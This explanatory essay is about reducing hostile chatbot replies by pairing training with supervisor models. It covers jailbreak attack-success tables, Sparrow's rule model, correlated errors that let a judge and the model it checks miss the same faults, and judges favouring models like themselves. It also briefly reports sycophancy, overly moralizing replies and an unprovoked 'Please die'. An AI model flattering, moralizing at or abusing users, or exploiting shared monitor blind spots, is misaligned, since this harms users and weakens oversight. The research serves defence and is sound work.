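Training and supervision can share most of their parts, and they differ mainly in when the correction happens. When a rewriter changes "Maybe learn to read the form before blaming me" to "The form lists a medium, so the warehouse sent a medium", the shop can save both versions and fine-tune its chatbot to prefer the second. The shop can also keep the judge that supplied the training reward and have it check the finished chatbot's drafts.

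The "baked-in" chatbot of Xu and colleagues, trained on data that a classifier had edited, was an early example of using a supervisor to shape training. When developers do this with live traffic, hostile replies are so rare that most of the saved pairs of original and rewritten replies may come from false alarms, in which the original needed no correction. Training on these pairs would mostly teach the chatbot to imitate the rewriter's style, which could make it blander without making it much less hostile. Someone should check the pairs before training, or the rewriter should leave acceptable replies unchanged so that they produce no pair.

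### Merging a critic into the main model

Gallego (2024), in *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks*, moved a critic into the main model in two steps. The first step averages the weights of the two models:

θ_merged = α × θ_main + (1 − α) × θ_critic

With α = 0.5, a weight that is 0.2 in the main model and 0.6 in the critic becomes 0.4. Averaging makes sense because each critic was a fine-tuned version of the main model it was averaged with, so every weight in one had a counterpart in the other.

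Gallego tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, according to Llama Guard 2.

| Defence | Mistral 7B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 70% |
| Model critiques and rewrites its own reply | 79% | 10% |
| Separate critic, main model rewrites | 54% | 4% |
| Merged model, no rewriting | 88% | 79% |
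| Merged model critiques and rewrites its own reply | 21% | 0% |

Merging a critic into the main model hardly improved Mistral's first drafts and made Mixtral's worse. It helped only when the merged model also critiqued and revised its drafts.

In the second step, Gallego had the smaller models rewrite their replies to 468 attacks and trained them to prefer the rewrites to the originals. Attacks then succeeded only 2% of the time, even though the models no longer wrote critiques or revisions. For styles of attack not in the training data, the rate was 2% for the merged model and 6% for the ordinary one. So a few hundred corrections from a supervisor, used as training data, worked better than running the supervisor on every reply. However, the attacks asked for harmful help, so a model could pass by flatly refusing. Learning to answer an angry customer calmly and usefully may well take more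 examples.

### Sparrow used one judge twice

DeepMind had taken the opposite approach in 2022 with Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search the web. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022) lists 23 rules for it. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) quotes two of them, "don't make threatening statements" and "don't make hateful or insulting comments". Other rules covered harmful advice and pretending to be human.

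Sparrow began as Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, with a prompt that described it as respectful, polite and inclusive. Participants tried to trick it into breaking its rules, and raters judged separately whether it had broken each one. This gives more precise labels than asking in general which of two replies is more harmful.

The researchers used these labels to train a rule model, another version of Chinchilla that predicts whether a reply breaks a rule. They used it for both training and supervision. During reinforcement learning, the reward combined its predictions with scores from a preference model trained to predict which answers people found most useful. At inference time, Sparrow wrote eight drafts, and the rule model helped choose which one to send.

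With both reinforcement learning and choice among drafts, participants could still make Sparrow break a rule 8% of the time. That was the lowest rate of any variant, including those that used only one of the two methods. The paper shows the rates for each method alone only as points on graphs, so it is hard to tell how much combining them helped. By DeepMind's account, the original prompted model broke the rules roughly three times as often as Sparrow. *Google’s Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, a newsletter summary, puts the original model's rate at 20%, or 2.5 times Sparrow's.

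Sparrow doesn't seem to have achieved this by refusing to answer. People judged 78% of its answers to factual questions plausible and supported by evidence, compared with 61% for the original model.

Violations fell overall, but insults did not become rarer, which is the most important result for hostile responses. A developer who looked only at the total for 23 rules would have missed this. Insults may have been uncommon from the start, since the original model already had instructions to be polite. If so, the rule model had few examples to learn from.

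Using the same judge for training and supervision can still help, because even a well-trained model occasionally writes something that training discouraged, and the judge can catch it in the draft. But the judge can't catch a kind of insult that it never recognised. Sparrow's rule model shared 64 of its 80 layers (the network's successive stages of computation) with the main model. Sharing layers saves memory, but it may also make both models miss the same problems.

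### How many hostile replies get through?

Suppose an untrained model would write 100 hostile replies per million, and training prevents 90 of them. Suppose also that a supervisor catches 95% of hostile replies and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. If the supervisor is as good at spotting the remaining ten as it would be at spotting the original 100, users will see one hostile reply in every two million.

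However, the ten hostile responses that remain after training will tend to be subtler than the original 100, like the remark about reading the form, because open swearing and threats are easy for a judge to penalise. The supervisor alone would have missed five of the original 100. If training fails to prevent those same five, the supervisor will catch only five of the remaining ten.

| Defence | Hostile replies reaching users, per million | False alarms, per million |
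|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 |
| Training only | 10 | 0 |
| Supervisor only | 5 | about 5,000 |
| Both, supervisor catches 95% of the rest | 0.5 | about 5,000 |
| Both, supervisor catches half of the rest | 5 | about 5,000 |

In the last row, users see exactly as many hostile replies as they would with the supervisor alone, so training would not have made the combined system safer in normal use. Training would still be worth having because it protects users whenever the supervisor is switched off or broken, and it leaves the supervisor less to correct.

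Training barely changes the number of false alarms, but it raises the cost of catching each hostile reply. If checking a reply costs a twentieth of a cent, a million checks cost $500. That comes to about $5 for each hostile reply caught from the untrained model, and between $53 and $100 for each one from the trained model.

Training can also make a supervisor's job easier, an effect this arithmetic leaves out. A trained model is more likely to produce a good draft, which may be why DIRECTOR's steering worked better when training also changed the language model's own weights.

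### Why both may miss the same insult

Everything between 0.5 and 5 depends on how much the two defences' failures overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for the errors that two models share:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. In the example, training fails for 10% of the 100 original hostile replies and the supervisor for 5%. Both fail for 0.5% of the replies if ρ is 0, and for 5% if ρ is at its maximum of about 0.69.

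To measure real correlations, the researchers had 15 open-weight models judge the same factual claims. They compared the models' written answers and also trained probes to read a verdict from each model's activations. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. In the shop's example, these correlations would leave 2.9 and 2.2 hostile replies per million, rather than the 0.5 a developer would expect from multiplying the error rates.

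Choosing a supervisor from another family therefore helps a little in theory. In the experiment, it made almost no difference to how often both models accepted the same false claim. With one type of probe, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another, it was 8.4% within and 8.9% across. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer should test the particular pair. Much of the overlap comes from how often each model errs, so an accurate supervisor from the same family can be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family.

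Using probes to read a model's activations didn't make errors more independent either. With the rate of "yes" answers matched, probes lowered the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers. A large panel of judges doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine frontier judges together gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

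Shared origins are one reason for the overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Errors were also more correlated between models that were individually accurate, so better models may not solve the problem. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report the same trend with accuracy, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

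Goel and colleagues also tested whether judges favor models that resemble them. Nine judge models marked answers to thousands of hard questions without seeing the correct answers. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a much bigger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. In a separate experiment with 12 pairs of models, a strong model learned more from a weaker one's labels when the two were less alike. A developer may therefore want the AI feedback, as well as the supervision, to come from a model unlike the one being trained.

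These studies used questions with right answers, and nobody seems to have measured the overlap for tone. Some overlap is likely, because models that learned from much the same web text will have picked up similar ideas of what counts as rude. If the same constitution guides both the training and the supervisor, neither will cover what it leaves out. For example, if the shop's principles forbid insults and threats but never mention condescension, the training would not discourage a reply such as "As I've already explained, the form lists a medium", and the supervisor would not block it, even if the two models were unrelated. Writing the supervisor's policy separately, preferably from real user complaints, would address this more directly than changing the model.

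Supervisors miss some faults simply because they lack context. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that failed to flag a faulty answer until the researchers also showed it the three passages behind the question. A deployed judge may receive the user's message but not the operator's instructions or policy. The shop's supervisor can't tell whether "You chose the medium yourself" is a fair correction or a false accusation unless it can read the order.

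A program can also find some shared errors without human labels. It gives each judge two opposite statements about a reply, such as "This reply belittles the customer" and "This reply does not belittle the customer", in separate conversations. A judge that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two judges both accept the two statements for the same 6 replies out of 100, they share an error on at least 6% of the replies. The true figure may be higher, because two judges that confidently call the same sneer respectful don't contradict themselves, and those mistakes matter most here.

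### What deployed systems do about tone

Companies usually use several defences together in a chatbot. Their published documents suggest that they rely mainly on training and instructions to control tone, and use supervisor models mostly against dangerous content.

In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic treats tone as part of the model's trained behaviour. The new model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which have "an excessively discouraging, dismissive, or moralizing tone toward the user". The rate of such replies is close to a measure of belittling. The two changes may be connected, since a model that learns not to flatter people could easily become too discouraging.

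The next layer is system instructions, which can set a polite tone or, as Grok's did, undo one. Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible than its predecessor to harmful system prompts, so training doesn't fully protect a model from bad instructions.

The supervisors in these documents screen for things other than hostile responses. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, and the probe used with them, look for questions about weapons. Claude Fable 5 has a safeguard for requests about developing frontier language models. When it triggers, an Opus model takes over, according to Anthropic's system card. In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reports the model's hacking ability without safeguards, which separates what the model can do from what the supervisors prevent.

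Developers can also limit an ability by leaving it out of training. In *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz says this is partly why Opus 5 is less capable in hacking and biological threats than its general ability would suggest. This approach would work poorly for rudeness because it would leave the model unprepared for abuse.

| Layer | Reported use for tone | Reported use for dangerous content |
|---|---|---|
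| Training | Constitution, character training, tests for flattery and moralizing | Refusals, and leaving out some relevant training |
| System instructions | Persona and manner | Limits on what the chatbot will discuss |
| Input and output classifiers | Categories for insults or harassment in ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard | Anthropic's classifiers for weapons, most categories in Llama Guard |
| Monitors of internal activity | None in these documents | Anthropic's probe for weapons questions |

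A company may run a tone monitor without announcing it, so the gap in the last row does not prove that none exists. But the division makes sense, because blocking a recipe for nerve gas justifies far more false alarms than blocking a sneering reply.

Two of these practices would also work well for tone. A shop could test its chatbot with and without the supervisor to learn whether the chatbot itself or the supervisor is preventing hostility. When the supervisor flags a draft, the program could have a second model write the answer instead of sending a stock apology, as long as the second model received the order details and a neutral summary of the quarrel.

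### Developers and renters

A laboratory that builds a model can use every method described so far. It can write a constitution, retrain the model, attach probes and keep using its training judge after release. A business that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can do most of this on a smaller scale. It has the weights, so it can fine-tune the model, add adapters, use guided decoding and monitor the model's internal activity.

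A business that rents a closed model has fewer options. It can write instructions, choose among drafts, and put a gate or a rewriter after the model. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, but the business controls only the training examples. It can't see the activations or change the provider's reward, and the trained tone may change when the provider replaces the model. Testing every new version on a fixed set of conversations with abusive, mistaken and friendly users would reveal such a change before customers noticed it.

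For someone who rents a model, its existing training has usually dealt with most open hostility, so a supervisor that checked every reply would raise mainly false alarms. The supervisor could instead check only replies to users who have already been rude. Suppose the model gives ten hostile replies per million, and eight of them are among the 1% of replies that go to these users. A supervisor that catches half of the hostile replies it checks would stop four and leave six, compared with five if it checked everything. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable replies, checking only this 1% would cut the false alarms from about 5,000 to 50. The false alarm rate would probably be higher in heated conversations, but even at 5% there would be about 500.

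This arrangement would miss an unprovoked reply such as Gemini's "Please die". The shop could catch such replies by adding a second gate that checks every reply, but only for threats and encouragement of suicide, and with a very high threshold.
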